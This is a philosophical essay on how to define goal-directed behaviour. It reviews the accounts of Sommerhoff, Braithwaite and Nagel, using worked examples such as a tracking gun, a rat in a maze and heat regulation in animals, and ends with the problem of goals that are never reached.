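Some goal-directed systems have no goal object. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how mammals keep the concentration of water in their blood at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water faster when the concentration rises too high, and the muscles release more water into the blood when it falls too low. The body returns to this state after a disturbance, but nothing in the process corresponds to the mouse in the cat example.

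This suggests that a goal should be a state that the system tends to maintain or restore. As Bedau describes this approach, the system need not settle exactly at the state, as long as it swings around it or keeps getting closer to it. The 1943 paper contains part of this idea, because Rosenblueth and colleagues measured error from a final state rather than from another object. A thermostat set to 20 degrees fits this description well, because it receives a signal from the room's current air and needs none from a room at 20 degrees.

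Taylor restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal. He said an object is under negative feedback if the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly to oppose whatever it is doing. This is a useful step towards a reductive definition, though we would still have to work out which state the opposition tends to produce.

It is harder to find a suitable state for the alchemist. He wants to reach the state of having the philosopher's stone. If there is no such stone, he can't be in that state, and nothing he does tends to bring it about or restore it. Treating his goal as a state rather than an object therefore still leaves the goal missing.

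One could avoid this problem by defining the goal as a state of the searcher alone, such as a full stomach for the cat or a feeling of satisfaction for the alchemist. These states are possible without a mouse in the hole or a stone in the crucible, but choosing them changes what the cat and the alchemist are after. If the alchemist only wanted to feel satisfied, a convincing fake would serve him as well as the real stone, and so would a drug that made him stop caring about it, yet he might well refuse both.

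It is better to ask what would happen if the object were there. If a mouse came out of the hole, the cat would pounce on it. This is true of the cat now, even if no mouse ever comes, just as an unused knife would cut if someone used it. The two cats at their mouseholes no longer differ under this definition, because both would pounce. Nor does it matter whether a signal from a mouse reaches the cat, since the definition now concerns what the cat would do.

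The conditional is less helpful with the philosopher's stone. If the stone were in front of him, the alchemist's behaviour would depend on what it looked like and whether he recognised it, and we cannot check either because there is no real stone. He might throw it away as a worthless lump, but that would not show that he had been looking for something else.

Even for the cat, the conditional is true of too many things. The cat might also pounce on a young rat or a piece of string, so we can't conclude from the pounce alone that it was waiting for a mouse. A definition based on the states a system tends to restore also covers things that nobody regards as goal-directed. Bedau points out that a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when something pushes it away.

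### A target value inside the system

Another reply is that something inside the system takes the place of the missing object. *The Things We Do*, which includes *The Engineering of Purpose* as a chapter, gives the example of a car's cruise control. When the driver reaches the speed she wants, say 65 miles per hour, she presses a "set" button, and that speed becomes the system's goal. If a hill slows the car to 60, the system detects the difference of 5 and supplies more fuel. The setting stays at 65 even if the hill is too steep for the car to get back to that speed.

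The same idea applies to searching. A household robot could store an image of a key, compare it with what its camera sees, and keep moving until the two match. It would search a house with no keys in the same way as a house with keys. If we replaced the image with a drawing of a unicorn, it would search for a unicorn. This accounts for every missing object we have considered so far. It also explains what the two cats have in common, if each cat's brain contains something that works like the stored image.

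The main drawback of defining the goal by a stored value is that it abandons the method of 1943, because an observer who records only inputs and outputs can't see that value. This hardly matters for the cruise control, because she can drive the car over several hills and find the speed to which it returns. She could also learn a good deal about the robot by showing it different objects and noting when it stops. But these tests would only be evidence about its goal. The image inside the robot would make it true that it is looking for keys, whereas Rosenblueth and Wiener had insisted that purpose should be recognisable from the act.

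It is also unclear which part of a system counts as its target value. Toilet cisterns, an example in *The Engineering of Purpose*, often have a line inside to mark the best water level. The line is there for the user, and the float doesn't respond to it. The distance between the float and the valve sets the level, and if someone changes this distance, the cistern fills to a different height. No part of the cistern stores a number or compares it with the actual level. If a goal requires a separate stored value, the cistern has no goal, and Watt's governor seems to have none either. But if any feature that determines where a system settles counts as a target value, then the shape of a bowl is a target value for the marble.

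Even when a machine clearly has a stored value, we can still ask what the value is for. Suppose the robot finds a photograph of a key and stops. It has made a mistake if it was looking for a key, but it has succeeded if it was looking for anything that matches its stored image. The image and the comparison are the same in either case, so we can't use them to decide which description is correct. If we say the photograph is the wrong thing to find because the image represents a key, we have to explain what makes it represent a key without assuming that the robot is trying to find keys. The same problem arises with the radar-controlled gun that destroyed the officer's car. It either mistook the car for a plane or hit exactly the kind of thing it was seeking, and we may not be able to tell which by inspecting its settings.

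## How did Sommerhoff and Braithwaite define goal-directedness by flexible behaviour?

Watching a system once rarely reveals its goal, as the radar-controlled gun illustrates, and looking inside it may not either. Watching it in many different circumstances is more informative. A cat that runs straight ahead and lands on a mouse might have been running that way anyway, but if it also catches mice that double back or hide behind a chair, luck is a poor explanation. Gerd Sommerhoff and the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite each based a definition of goal-directedness on this flexibility. Neither definition requires signals from a goal object or a target value inside the system.

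### Russell's marks of directive activity

Biologists already had plenty of examples. The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell collected many of them in *The Directiveness of Organic Activities* (1945), and an abridged chapter of the book later appeared as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018). He listed five marks of goal-directed activity, which he thought hold normally but not without exception:

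1. The activity stops when the organism reaches the goal.
2. If the organism does not reach the goal, the activity usually continues.
3. The organism may vary its methods, either by switching to another when one fails or by relying more on one to make up for a weakness in another.
4. The organism can reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

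Experiments on blood show that the activity stops once the goal is reached. If experimenters give an animal extra blood, its body destroys the surplus red cells, and if they take blood away, its marrow makes new ones. But when they bled a rabbit and quickly replaced the blood by transfusion, its body did neither, because it already had the normal amount. The activity can also persist for a long time when the goal is not reached. A flicker, a North American woodpecker, commonly lays five to nine eggs, but one in Massachusetts laid 71 eggs in 73 days in 1883, when someone robbed its nest daily.

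*Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube, can respond to a stream of irritating particles in several ways. At first it bends away. If the particles keep coming, it briefly reverses the current that draws water towards it, then contracts into its tube. Finally, it breaks loose and swims away to make a new tube. The early steps do not always come in the same order. Growth can be just as flexible. If a newt loses the lens of its eye, a new one develops from the upper edge of the iris, which plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo.

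Russell knew that a stone rolling down a hill also comes to a definite end. He accepted that a non-living system may reach the same equilibrium from different starting points, so this alone does not distinguish the newt from the stone. He found "active persistence" distinctive, together with the use of alternative means and success in the face of difficulties. He attributed all this to a striving that is usually unconscious. He concluded that the goal helps determine the activity, "though we do not know how", and denied that mechanism could explain it.

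Russell's examples don't support so strong a conclusion. Different starting points can lead to the same end even if each one completely determines the route that follows. The device on the track that halves its distance from the target at each step gets close whether it starts 8 metres away or 80, yet its starting position and its rule determine every movement. So one can accept Russell's descriptions of the newt and the rabbit without accepting his claim about striving, provided one can describe the flexibility in causal terms.

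### Plasticity and persistence

Later writers usually distinguish two kinds of flexibility, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic with respect to an outcome if the system reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different causal paths. It is persistent if the system makes compensating changes when a disturbance would otherwise prevent the outcome. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, uses the example of a falcon, which flies towards its prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way. The system need only compensate for a certain range of disturbances, so the falcon's behaviour is persistent even though it cannot compensate for being shot.

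The two properties often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An archer can hit a target from many places in a field but cannot correct the arrow for a gust of wind once it has left the bow. A tram with a speed regulator compensates for hills and headwinds on its way to the terminus, but it may have only one depot to start from and one track to follow.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measured persistence and plasticity in bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant and in a person following a heat gradient. They measured persistence by how much more likely than chance the subject is to move towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by how much a more distant start lengthens the subject's path. They concluded that the two properties come in degrees and seem to be partly independent.

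Both definitions avoid the word "goal", as a reductive definition must. But because the definition of persistence includes the word "otherwise", persistence depends on a claim about what would have happened without compensation. A disturbance is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. When the system does compensate, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so we can only compare the falcon with something that doesn't adjust, such as a thrown stone. Sommerhoff's definition makes claims about what would have happened explicit.

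### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Sommerhoff published his definition in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He wanted to state exactly what biologists mean when they call a response appropriate to its circumstances. He proposed that, because of an earlier event, the response and the circumstances vary together in a way that still brings about the outcome. He called this relation directive correlation.

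The definition involves an outcome *G*, a response *R* and a state of the environment *E* at the same time as the response. It also involves an earlier event or condition *V*, which Sommerhoff called the "coenetic variable", from the Greek for "common", because it influences both *R* and *E*. In slightly simplified form, *R* is directively correlated with *E* with respect to *G* if all of the following hold:

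- *V* could have taken other values within some range, and in the circumstances any such change would have changed both *E* and *R*.
- For every value of *V* in that range, including the actual one, the resulting *E* and *R* together bring about *G*.
- An *E* that results from one value of *V* would not bring about *G* in combination with an *R* that results from another.
- *E* and *R* are independent variables, so that the state of one at a given moment does not by itself fix the state of the other at that moment.

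In a hypothetical example, a gun hits an aircraft only if its aim, on some scale, is twice the aircraft's speed. The pilot chooses a speed of 1, 2 or 3, and a few seconds later the gun fires. The pilot's choice is *V*, the aircraft's speed when the gun fires is *E*, the gun's aim is *R*, and a hit is *G*. The table compares three guns.

| Speed of the aircraft | Aim needed | Tracking gun | Stuck gun | Sluggish gun |
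|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, hit | 4, miss | 3, miss |
| 2 | 4 | 4, hit | 4, hit | 4, hit |
| 3 | 6 | 6, hit | 4, miss | 5, miss |

If the pilot chooses speed 2, all three guns aim at 4 and hit. Someone who saw only these shots could not tell the guns apart. But only the tracking gun's aim is directively correlated with the aircraft's speed. The stuck gun would have aimed at 4 whatever the pilot did. The sluggish gun would have changed its aim in the right direction, but not by enough. Directive correlation therefore depends on what would have happened at speeds 1 and 3, even if no aircraft ever flies past at those speeds.

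The newt's eye is a biological case in which each variable has just two values. The surgeon either removes the lens or leaves it in place, and this affects both the state of the eye and whether the iris grows a new lens. The eye ends up with one lens if the original stays and nothing grows, or if the original is removed and a new one grows. The other two combinations would leave it with two lenses or none.

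The clause about mismatched combinations requires the match between response and environment to make a difference to the outcome. If the gun fired shells so powerful that any aim would destroy the aircraft, accurate tracking would not be what brought it down. This requirement is sensible, but it raises the same difficulty as Ducasse's example of a boy who shakes down an apple that was about to fall anyway. A gun that tracks its target more accurately than it needs to still seems to be aiming at it. The clause also needs some tolerance, since a real gun can hit when its aim is slightly off.

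A seesaw shows why *E* and *R* must be independent. When someone pushes one end down by 10 centimetres, the other end rises by the same distance and the middle stays where it is. The push influences both ends, and any other combination of heights would put the middle somewhere else. The seesaw also satisfies Perry's formula *E* + *R* = *C*, because the two changes always add to zero. Yet nobody would say that one end rises in response to the other in order to keep the middle steady. The plank is rigid, so the position of one end fixes the position of the other at every moment. An aircraft's speed does not fix a gun's aim in this way, because someone could turn the gun by hand while the aircraft flew on at the same speed. The two match only because both depend on what the pilot did earlier.

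The frog that strikes at a fly too quickly to correct its movement is a problem for the 1943 account but not for Sommerhoff's definition. The fly's position and motion just before the strike influence both where the fly will be and where the frog aims. If the fly had been a little to the left, the frog would have struck to the left. Either feedback or a single good calculation can produce such a match.

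The definition also puts no limit on the time between *V* and *R*, and Sommerhoff used it for learning and evolutionary adaptation as well as for behaviour. For example, the winters of the last few thousand years help to determine both how much snow lies on a mountain today and, through natural selection, how white the hares' coats are. But a white coat, like a stag's antlers, has a function and does not pursue a goal. Directive correlation therefore covers more than goal-directed behaviour, unless it is restricted to things that a system does.

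Directive correlation is also defined relative to a particular outcome. Sommerhoff's conditions let us test whether a response is directed at a given outcome, but whoever applies the definition has to supply that outcome, because the conditions don't pick out one as the right one to test. The British cybernetician Ross Ashby returned to directive correlation several times in his notebooks between 1958 and 1963, and ashby.info's index to those pages, *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, has an entry for its "need for goal".

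### Braithwaite's variancy

Braithwaite presented his account in a lecture of 1946–47 and developed it in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He wanted to know how we can explain an event by something that comes after it. He thought intentional action relatively easy to deal with, because the intention comes before the action and can be an ordinary cause of it. He took plasticity to be the distinctive feature of goal-directed behaviour that involves no such intention, which includes most of what Russell described.

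A system's initial state *s* and the field conditions *f*, which are the causally relevant circumstances outside the system, together determine a chain of events. For a given *s* and outcome *G*, the variancy is the set of all field conditions *f* under which the chain ends in *G*. The system's behaviour is plastic with respect to *G* if this set has more than one member.

Suppose a hungry rat starts at one end of a maze. Short, medium and long corridors all lead to the same door at the other end, with food behind it. An experimenter sets up one of four blockages.

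| Blockage | What the rat does | Does it reach the food? |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | Takes the middle corridor | Yes |
| Short and middle corridors | Takes the long corridor | Yes |
| Middle corridor | Takes the short corridor | Yes |
| The door | Tries all three corridors | No |

If these are the only possible conditions, the rat's variancy with respect to reaching the food has three members, so its behaviour is plastic. A clockwork mouse that always runs down the short corridor would reach the food only when the middle corridor is blocked, so its variancy has one member and its behaviour is not plastic.

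This result depends on how we count conditions. If the experimenter uses a red barrier in the middle corridor one day and a blue one the next, the clockwork mouse seems to reach the food under two conditions. Braithwaite can reply that the colour is not part of the field conditions, because it doesn't affect the mouse. The reply works here, but it makes the number of conditions in the variancy depend on what affects the system.

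The variancy also depends on the initial state. A rat that has just eaten may ignore the food whatever the experimenter does, and its variancy is then empty. This is the right result, because reaching the food is probably not the rat's goal at that moment. Russell similarly observed that a well-fed animal normally stops feeding.

### Prediction and explanation

Suppose we have watched hungry rats in this maze many times. Tomorrow the experimenter will block the short corridor, the middle one or both, but we don't know which. We can't predict which way the rat will turn, but we can predict that it will reach the food. Usually, the next few moments are easier to predict than the distant result. The prediction is reasonable as long as all the likely conditions belong to the variancy. If the experimenter might also block the door, we should be less confident.

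Braithwaite described two ways of finding out what the variancy contains. The first is to use the relevant causal laws to work out what would happen under each set of conditions, as an engineer might for a torpedo. But she could then predict the torpedo's path directly, and mentioning its goal would add little. The second is to infer the variancy from past cases in which similar systems reached the outcome. This is how we know about the rat, and it requires no knowledge of the rat's brain. Braithwaite thought teleological explanation was most valuable in the second kind of case.

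The inference is an ordinary induction, with the usual weaknesses. If we have seen rats find their way around wooden barriers, we may expect them to find their way around a glass one, but we have less reason to expect this if the corridor smells of cat. The more varied the past trials, the better our grounds for predicting how the rats will respond to a new obstacle.

We can now say that the rat turned into the middle corridor "to reach the food" without supposing that the food, or the later meal, caused the turn. This places the turn in a chain that ends at the food, and implies that the rat would also have got there under some other conditions. But it falls short of what Perry wanted, because the fact that the turn leads to food doesn't help explain why the rat made it. In Braithwaite's account, the rat's state and the blockage fully explain the turn. Knowing the variancy gives us good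 reason to expect the rat to reach the food, but not to expect that particular turn, so it explains the run's success better than its individual steps.

### How the two definitions differ

Both men defined goal-directedness by what happens across a range of circumstances, but Sommerhoff also required the response to depend on those circumstances. Lee and McShea point out that anything wandering at random in one or two dimensions will eventually reach any given place, unless something fences it off or repels it. Suppose a toy beetle wanders around a room, making irregular turns, and stops when it touches a lump of sugar. Given enough time, it will find the lump almost wherever we put it. Its variancy is therefore enormous, and by Braithwaite's definition its behaviour is plastic with respect to finding sugar. Sommerhoff's definition excludes it, because moving the lump to another corner would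 not change the beetle's turns before it touched the sugar. One could add a time limit to Braithwaite's definition, but the beetle would still find the sugar in time whenever the lump happened to lie near its path.

Sommerhoff's definition is explicitly counterfactual: it concerns what would have followed if *V* had been different. Braithwaite's is also counterfactual, though less obviously, because the variancy has to include conditions that nobody has tried and that may never occur. If it were only a record of successful trials, a newly hatched falcon would have no plasticity until someone tested it, and a rat would become more plastic whenever an experimenter built another barrier. Past trials are evidence of what the variancy contains, just as firing at aircraft of different speeds would provide evidence about the gun.

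The two definitions also treat success differently. Sommerhoff's requires the actual response and environment to be among the combinations that bring about the outcome. If an unexpected gust makes the shell miss, the aim of that shot is not directively correlated with the aircraft's speed with respect to a hit, even if the gun would have hit in still air. Braithwaite's definition allows for a single failure. The rat can't reach the food when the door is blocked, but its behaviour is still plastic because it would have reached the food under the other blockages. The system must still succeed under some conditions, however, and critics objected that there may be goals nobody ever reaches.

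Later writers disagree about how much mechanism Sommerhoff required. Lee and McShea classify both his account and Braithwaite's as behavioural, in contrast to accounts of a system's internal workings. Tugby groups Braithwaite with Rosenblueth and his colleagues, but lists Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel among those who added "mechanistic or modal constraints", where "modal" means concerning what is possible. "Modal" fits Sommerhoff better than "mechanistic". His definition requires that *V* causally influence both the response and the environment, but he allowed that influence to pass through nerves, wires or many generations of hares. Braithwaite required only that the initial state and the field conditions determine what happens.

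This neutrality lets the same definition apply to a rat and a torpedo, but it leaves open what makes either of them flexible. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) starts from Braithwaite's plasticity to define a kind of goal-directedness that most physicalists would reject. Russell could have accepted every entry in the rat's table and still attributed the rat's success to striving. Nagel looked for the explanation in how a system's parts respond to one another.

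## How did Nagel turn goal-directedness into a property of a system?

One chapter of Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961), a book about explanation in the natural and social sciences, considers whether biology needs a kind of explanation that physics does not. Like Rosenblueth and his co-authors, Nagel blamed the distrust of teleology on the belief that it makes future events "active agents in their own realization" (quoted in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*). Suppes, a former student of Nagel's, says in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012) that Nagel endorsed the approach of Sommerhoff and of Wiener and his colleagues, partly because it applies to physical systems as well as living ones.

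Nagel's version differs from Braithwaite's mainly in dividing the system into parts. Braithwaite described the rat by a single initial state and asked under which outside conditions it would reach the food, whereas Nagel asked what the other parts do when one changes.

### The definition

Nagel called a goal-directed system "directively organized". As Tugby sets it out, the definition has these elements:

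1. There is a system *S* in an environment *E*.
2. *G* is a state that *S* is in, or could be in under some conditions.
3. *S* has parts *A*, *B*, *C* and so on, which causally affect whether *G* occurs. A state variable describes the condition of each part, and the values of all these variables together give the state of *S* at that time.
4. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take *S* out of *G* if the other parts stayed as they were.
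5. When a primary variation occurs, other parts change in such a way that at some later time *S* is still in *G*, or is tending towards it.
6. This holds for some range of primary variations. The more inclusive the range, the more directively organised the system is.

The state variables do not have to be numbers, so a valve that is either open or shut can count as a part. Nagel also required the variables to be independent of one another, mainly to exclude cases like the marble in a bowl. He added a variable for the environment to cover outside disturbances, and treated changes in it the same way.

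### A worked case

Suppose a small animal loses 5 units of heat a minute through its skin, and its muscles produce 5. Let *G* be the condition that heat production and heat loss differ by at most 1 unit a minute. The night turns cold and the loss rises to 8. If production stayed at 5, the difference would be 3 and *G* would no longer hold, so the rise to 8 is a primary variation. If the animal shivers and production rises to 8, *G* holds.

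The table compares this animal, whose muscles can make up to 10 units a minute, with one whose production is stuck at 5.

| Heat lost | Production stuck at 5 | Production that adjusts, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Difference 0, *G* holds | Makes 5, difference 0, *G* holds |
| 6 | Difference 1, *G* holds | Makes 6, difference 0, *G* holds |
| 8 | Difference 3, *G* fails | Makes 8, difference 0, *G* holds |
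| 11 | Difference 6, *G* fails | Makes 10, difference 1, *G* holds |
| 12 | Difference 7, *G* fails | Makes 10, difference 2, *G* fails |

A rise in heat loss from 5 to 6 isn't a primary variation, because *G* would survive it even if the muscles did nothing. At a loss of 12, the muscles are making all the heat they can, so *G* fails and does not return until the loss falls. This failure doesn't refute the claim that the animal is directively organised, because the claim covers only losses from 0 to 11. If the cold damaged the muscles so badly that they stopped adjusting at all, the animal would lose its organisation as well as its heat balance.

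The muscles may take a minute to respond, and *G* fails during that minute. Nagel's definition allows for this delay because it concerns the system's state at a later time. It also excludes coincidences. An animal whose muscles warm up at six every evening, whatever the weather, will keep *G* if the cold happens to arrive at six. But if the cold had arrived at noon, heat production would not have changed, so this animal does not compensate for a range of losses. The stuck gun that hits an aircraft flying at the right speed fails Sommerhoff's test for a similar reason.

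Degrees of organisation are easy to compare when one range contains the other. If another animal's muscles can make anything from 0 to 15 units, it can cope with losses up to 16 and is more directively organised than the first. But an animal that always makes between 4 and 15 units can cope with losses from 3 to 16. It does better than the first animal in the cold but worse in the heat, so the definition doesn't rank them.

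The choice of *G* needs care too. An animal that always makes 1 unit less heat than it loses stays in *G* while it slowly freezes to death. If we meant *G* to be a steady body temperature, we chose the wrong condition, but we can't learn that from the pattern of compensation. Nagel did say that *G* must be "distinctive" of the system, not merely accidental. Tugby takes this to imply that a system's goal is part of what makes it the system it is. The restriction is sensible, but "distinctive" is vague. If a state is distinctive of a system only because it is what the system is for, the definition is no longer reductive.

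The heat example also suits the definition unusually well, because the animal starts in *G* and stays there. A cat chasing a mouse has not yet caught it, so the cat's behaviour must qualify by "tending towards" *G*. That phrase could mean that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing further disturbed it, but it can't mean "aiming at". When the mouse turns, the cat would go off course if it kept running in the same direction, and the change in its stride compensates for this.

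### Water in the blood

Nagel's own biological example, which Bedau describes, was the mechanism that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water. *S* consists of the blood, the kidneys and the muscles, and *G* is a water concentration close to 90 per cent. Drinking or sweating can cause a primary variation.

If 100 grams of blood contain 90 grams of water, the blood is 90 per cent water. A drink that adds 10 grams of water brings this to 100 grams in 110, or about 91 per cent, and the kidneys can compensate by removing the extra 10 grams. If sweating instead takes 10 grams from the original blood, 80 grams of water remain in 90, or about 89 per cent, and the muscles have to release 10 grams to make up the loss. The kidneys can slow down when water is short, but this does not replace the lost water.

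This example shows why Nagel attributed the goal to the system. Neither the kidneys nor the muscles could keep the blood at 90 per cent water by themselves. An investigator who studied only the kidneys would see them remove water at varying rates, but would have to look at the blood to discover that this keeps its water content constant.

### Restating teleology in causal terms

Nagel claimed that we can restate a teleological statement in causal terms without losing any of its content. On his account, instead of saying that an animal shivers in order to keep its heat in balance, we could say that its heat loss rose, that the balance would have failed if its muscles had not changed, that the muscles made more heat, and that within certain limits their heat output would have matched other losses too. These claims don't mention an aim or treat a later event as the cause of an earlier one.

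Biologists prefer teleological statements and physicists prefer causal ones, which may seem odd if the two are equivalent. According to Tugby, Nagel thought the choice depends on context and on where we direct our attention. A teleological explanation emphasises the end of a process, while a causal one emphasises the conditions that produce it. Physicists can use teleological language too. Suppes reports Nagel's point that one can formulate classical mechanics in terms of quantities that a system minimises or maximises, though nobody concludes from this that a planet is trying to minimise anything.

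The restatement includes more than many speakers have in mind. People said that animals shiver to keep warm long before anyone measured heat loss, so their statement can't have specified a range from 0 to 11. Nagel could reply that the statement implies only that some such range exists.

It is harder to decide whether the restatement leaves anything out. In the restatement, the cold and the way the animal's parts are connected explain the shivering, and the fact that shivering restores the balance is a further fact about it. Like Braithwaite's account of the rat, this falls short of what Perry wanted, and anyone who shares Perry's view will think the most important part is lost. But if people say "in order to" only to pick out a pattern of compensation, nothing is missing. Ordinary usage is probably not precise enough to settle the question.

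Nagel was more cautious about which systems count as goal-directed than his formal definition suggests. He pointed out that before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they believed everything had a natural place. Physicists later stopped regarding them as goal-directed. In 1961 he left open whether the distinction always has an identifiable objective basis, or whether the same system could be classified either way depending on the observer's perspective and assumptions.

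### Intentions, programs and systems

Nagel returned to the subject in two lectures at Columbia University in March 1977, which he published together as "Teleology Revisited". He now called his approach the "system-property view" and compared it with two rivals.

According to the intentional view, behaviour is goal-directed if it comes from an agent who has an outcome in mind and wants to bring it about. Ducasse and Taylor had defined purpose in much this way. Like Braithwaite, Nagel accepted that an intention can be an ordinary cause, but he wanted a definition that also covered organisms without intentions, parts of organisms, and machines.

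In 1976, the philosopher Andrew Woodfield tried to extend the intentional view to such cases. He argued that our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, and that a broader concept applies to any process whose inner cause is enough like wanting. Nagel objected that a tadpole's genes, which presumably guide its growth into a frog, do not resemble a desire or a belief in any useful sense. Okasha thinks this objection is strong, because growth isn't much like deliberate pursuit. He adds that Woodfield may still be right that biologists partly model other organisms on people when they attribute goals to them.

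Nagel's best-known objection to Mayr's program view was that the knee reflex is programmed but has no goal. Suppes explains that the reflex lacks persistence. This gives Nagel a reason for his verdict but weakens his objection, because Mayr did not accept persistence as the test of goal-directedness. Nagel also found it hard to apply Mayr's distinction between closed programs, which are fixed, and open ones, which learning can modify. He also argued that if Mayr consistently excluded automatic processes, he would have to exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include.

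Nagel's main objection was that we judge behaviour to be goal-directed without being able to examine any program behind it. Suppes (1980) agreed in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*. Okasha replies that Nagel confused what makes something goal-directed with how we find out that it is. The reply is convincing, because people could recognise gold long before they knew about atoms, even though its atomic structure is what makes it gold.

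The objection is also a problem for Nagel's own view. He held that a system is goal-directed "in virtue of the organization of its parts", but most people who watch a falcon hunt know as little about its nerves as about its genes. If they can recognise the falcon's goal without knowing how its parts are organised, then by Nagel's reasoning that organisation can't be what makes the falcon goal-directed either. Nagel could answer that we infer the organisation from the falcon's flexible behaviour, but Mayr could also answer that we infer the program from that behaviour.

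Suppes noted in his review that the two views are consistent. A program might make the parts of a system compensate for one another, just as a chip in a thermostat makes a boiler respond to the temperature of a room. Nagel's 1961 definition doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the compensation, so the mechanism could be a program. The views then differ only on whether a system with the same pattern of compensation but no program is goal-directed, and Nagel holds that it is.

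### Functions as contributions to goals

Nagel's second lecture used goals to explain functions. In Tugby's reconstruction of Nagel's account, an item performs a function in a system at a given time if what it does at that time contributes causally to one of the system's goals. For example, shivering performs a function in a cold animal because it helps keep the animal's temperature steady. Since Nagel had defined goals without teleological words, he could define functions without them too.

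Tugby points out that we can often identify a system's goal before we know what its parts are for, by disturbing the system and observing what it restores. A physiologist could discover that blood returns to 90 per cent water before knowing which organs are responsible. The account would be circular if we had to know what the parts were for first.

Nagel's account can also cover things that have functions but do not pursue goals. A stag's antlers, for example, have a function if they contribute to a goal of the stag, perhaps winning a fight for mates. The goal of the movement of Wright's plankton, constant light, is not its function, so Nagel would have to attribute another goal to the plankton, such as survival, and say that following the light contributes to it. This is plausible, but it makes the account of functions depend on very general goals that are harder to test than a preference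 for a certain brightness.

The philosopher Michael Ruse thought Nagel's account counted too many effects as functions. If dogs are directed towards survival and their long hair harbours fleas, Ruse claimed, Nagel would have to say that one function of the hair is to harbour fleas. Nagel replied that this would be a function only if the fleas helped the dog to survive, for instance by making it immune to some disease. But if a flea bite wakes a dog just in time to escape a fire, harbouring fleas has contributed to its survival and so has performed a function. Nagel admitted that there seemed to be a problem if every effect that contributes to some goal counts as a function. Suppes thought him too pessimistic, since scientists in a developed field consider only a restricted range of effects. That may be true, but Nagel's definition does not specify which effects to leave out.

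Nagel thought that statements about functions explain effects and need not explain causes. The statement that chlorophyll enables green plants to perform photosynthesis, given water, carbon dioxide and sunlight, explains what chlorophyll does in the plant, but not how the plant came to contain it. Carl Hempel had objected that a function can't explain why an item is present if something else would have performed it equally well. Nagel replied that we may still be able to establish the actual cause of an event that has several possible causes, as when a doctor determines why a patient died. This shows that we can find out which item performs the function in a particular plant, but it doesn't answer Hempel's question about why the plant has that item rather than another.

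### Leaving out design, natural selection and mind

Nagel's analysis deliberately leaves out where a system came from. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby describes goal-directedness on this view as a "here-and-now" property, which a system has because of its present organisation. Natural selection may explain why mammals have kidneys that respond to the water in their blood, and an engineer's plans may explain why a thermostat responds to temperature, but neither fact is part of having a goal. A working thermostat formed by lightning fusing scrap metal would have the same goal as one from a factory.

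A reductive definition can't appeal to a designer's intentions, and Nagel also left out consciousness. A person who deliberately walks to a shop and finds another route when a road is closed may have a goal in his sense, but only because of how she would respond to such obstacles, not because she is aware of what she is doing.

This lets a biologist study the goals of an unfamiliar organism without first settling its evolutionary history or whether it has a mind. It also means that damage can remove a goal. Suppose disease stops a mammal's kidneys and muscles from responding to the amount of water in its blood. The system no longer compensates when the animal drinks or sweats, so on Nagel's definition it is no longer directed at keeping the blood at 90 per cent water. Yet a vet would say that the system is failing to control the animal's water, which seems to imply that controlling it is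 still the system's goal.

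## Can a system have a goal that it never reaches?

A dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, but nobody comes and it never gets out. Scheffler used this example, which Tugby retells, to raise a problem for Braithwaite. The dog is obviously trying to leave the cave, but Braithwaite explained a step in a system's behaviour by placing it in a causal chain that ends in some outcome, and this chain ends with the dog still inside. One can put the objection as follows:

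1. Behaviour is directed at an outcome only if it belongs to a causal chain that ends in that outcome.
2. The dog's pawing belongs to no chain that ends with the dog outside.
3. The pawing is therefore not directed at getting outside.

The second claim is part of the story and the conclusion is false, so the first claim must be wrong. This is the goal-failure counterexample. It doesn't depend on a missing goal object, because the world outside the cave exists and the dog could reach it if someone opened the door.

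Braithwaite's definition of plasticity allows for an occasional failure, but his account of individual steps does not. Suppose the rat in the maze turns into the middle corridor on Monday and gets the food. On Tuesday the experimenter locks the door, and the rat makes the same turn in the same state. Only Monday's turn belongs to a chain that ends at the food. We would have to say that the rat turned in order to reach the food on Monday but not on Tuesday, although the rat is no different until it gets to the door.

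The philosopher Lowell Nissen complained in 1997 that accounts like Braithwaite's cover only "trial and success" and leave out, as Tugby quotes him, "the large amount of behavior directed to goals never reached".

Braithwaite could appeal to similar behaviour that succeeded in the past, since most of us have seen dogs paw at doors until someone let them out. That appeal helps less with a torpedo that has a crossed wire and overshoots every ship, like the badly damped machine in the 1943 paper. Other torpedoes of the same model have hit ships, but they don't have the crossed wire. If "similar" means "built to the same design", the torpedo's goal depends on what its designers meant to build. If it means "wired in the same way", no similar torpedo has ever hit anything.

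### What would have happened without the obstacle

Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the chain end in the goal, but we would then need another way to tell which unreached outcome is the goal. As with the cat at the mousehole, the obvious way is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if someone had opened the door, the dog would have left the cave. Nagel described in similar terms how the body regulates the water in its blood.

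In 1976, Woodfield considered a general definition that allows for unreached goals, on behalf of someone like Braithwaite and not as his own view. It applies when the field conditions would belong to the variancy (the set of conditions under which the system reaches the goal) except that an obstacle is present or something essential is absent. Woodfield called such an absence an obstacle too. The behaviour is directed at an outcome if it would have ended there without the obstacle. For the rat, the obstacle is the locked door, and for the cat at the empty mousehole, it is the lack of a mouse.

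This definition depends on what counts as an obstacle, and Tugby argues that neither of the obvious ways of explaining the word works. We could list the obstacles, but the list would never be complete, because a rockfall, a broken leg or a bear outside might keep the dog in the cave just as a door might. Or we could define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome. The definition of goal-directedness would then require only that the dog would get out unless something stopped it, which is trivially true.

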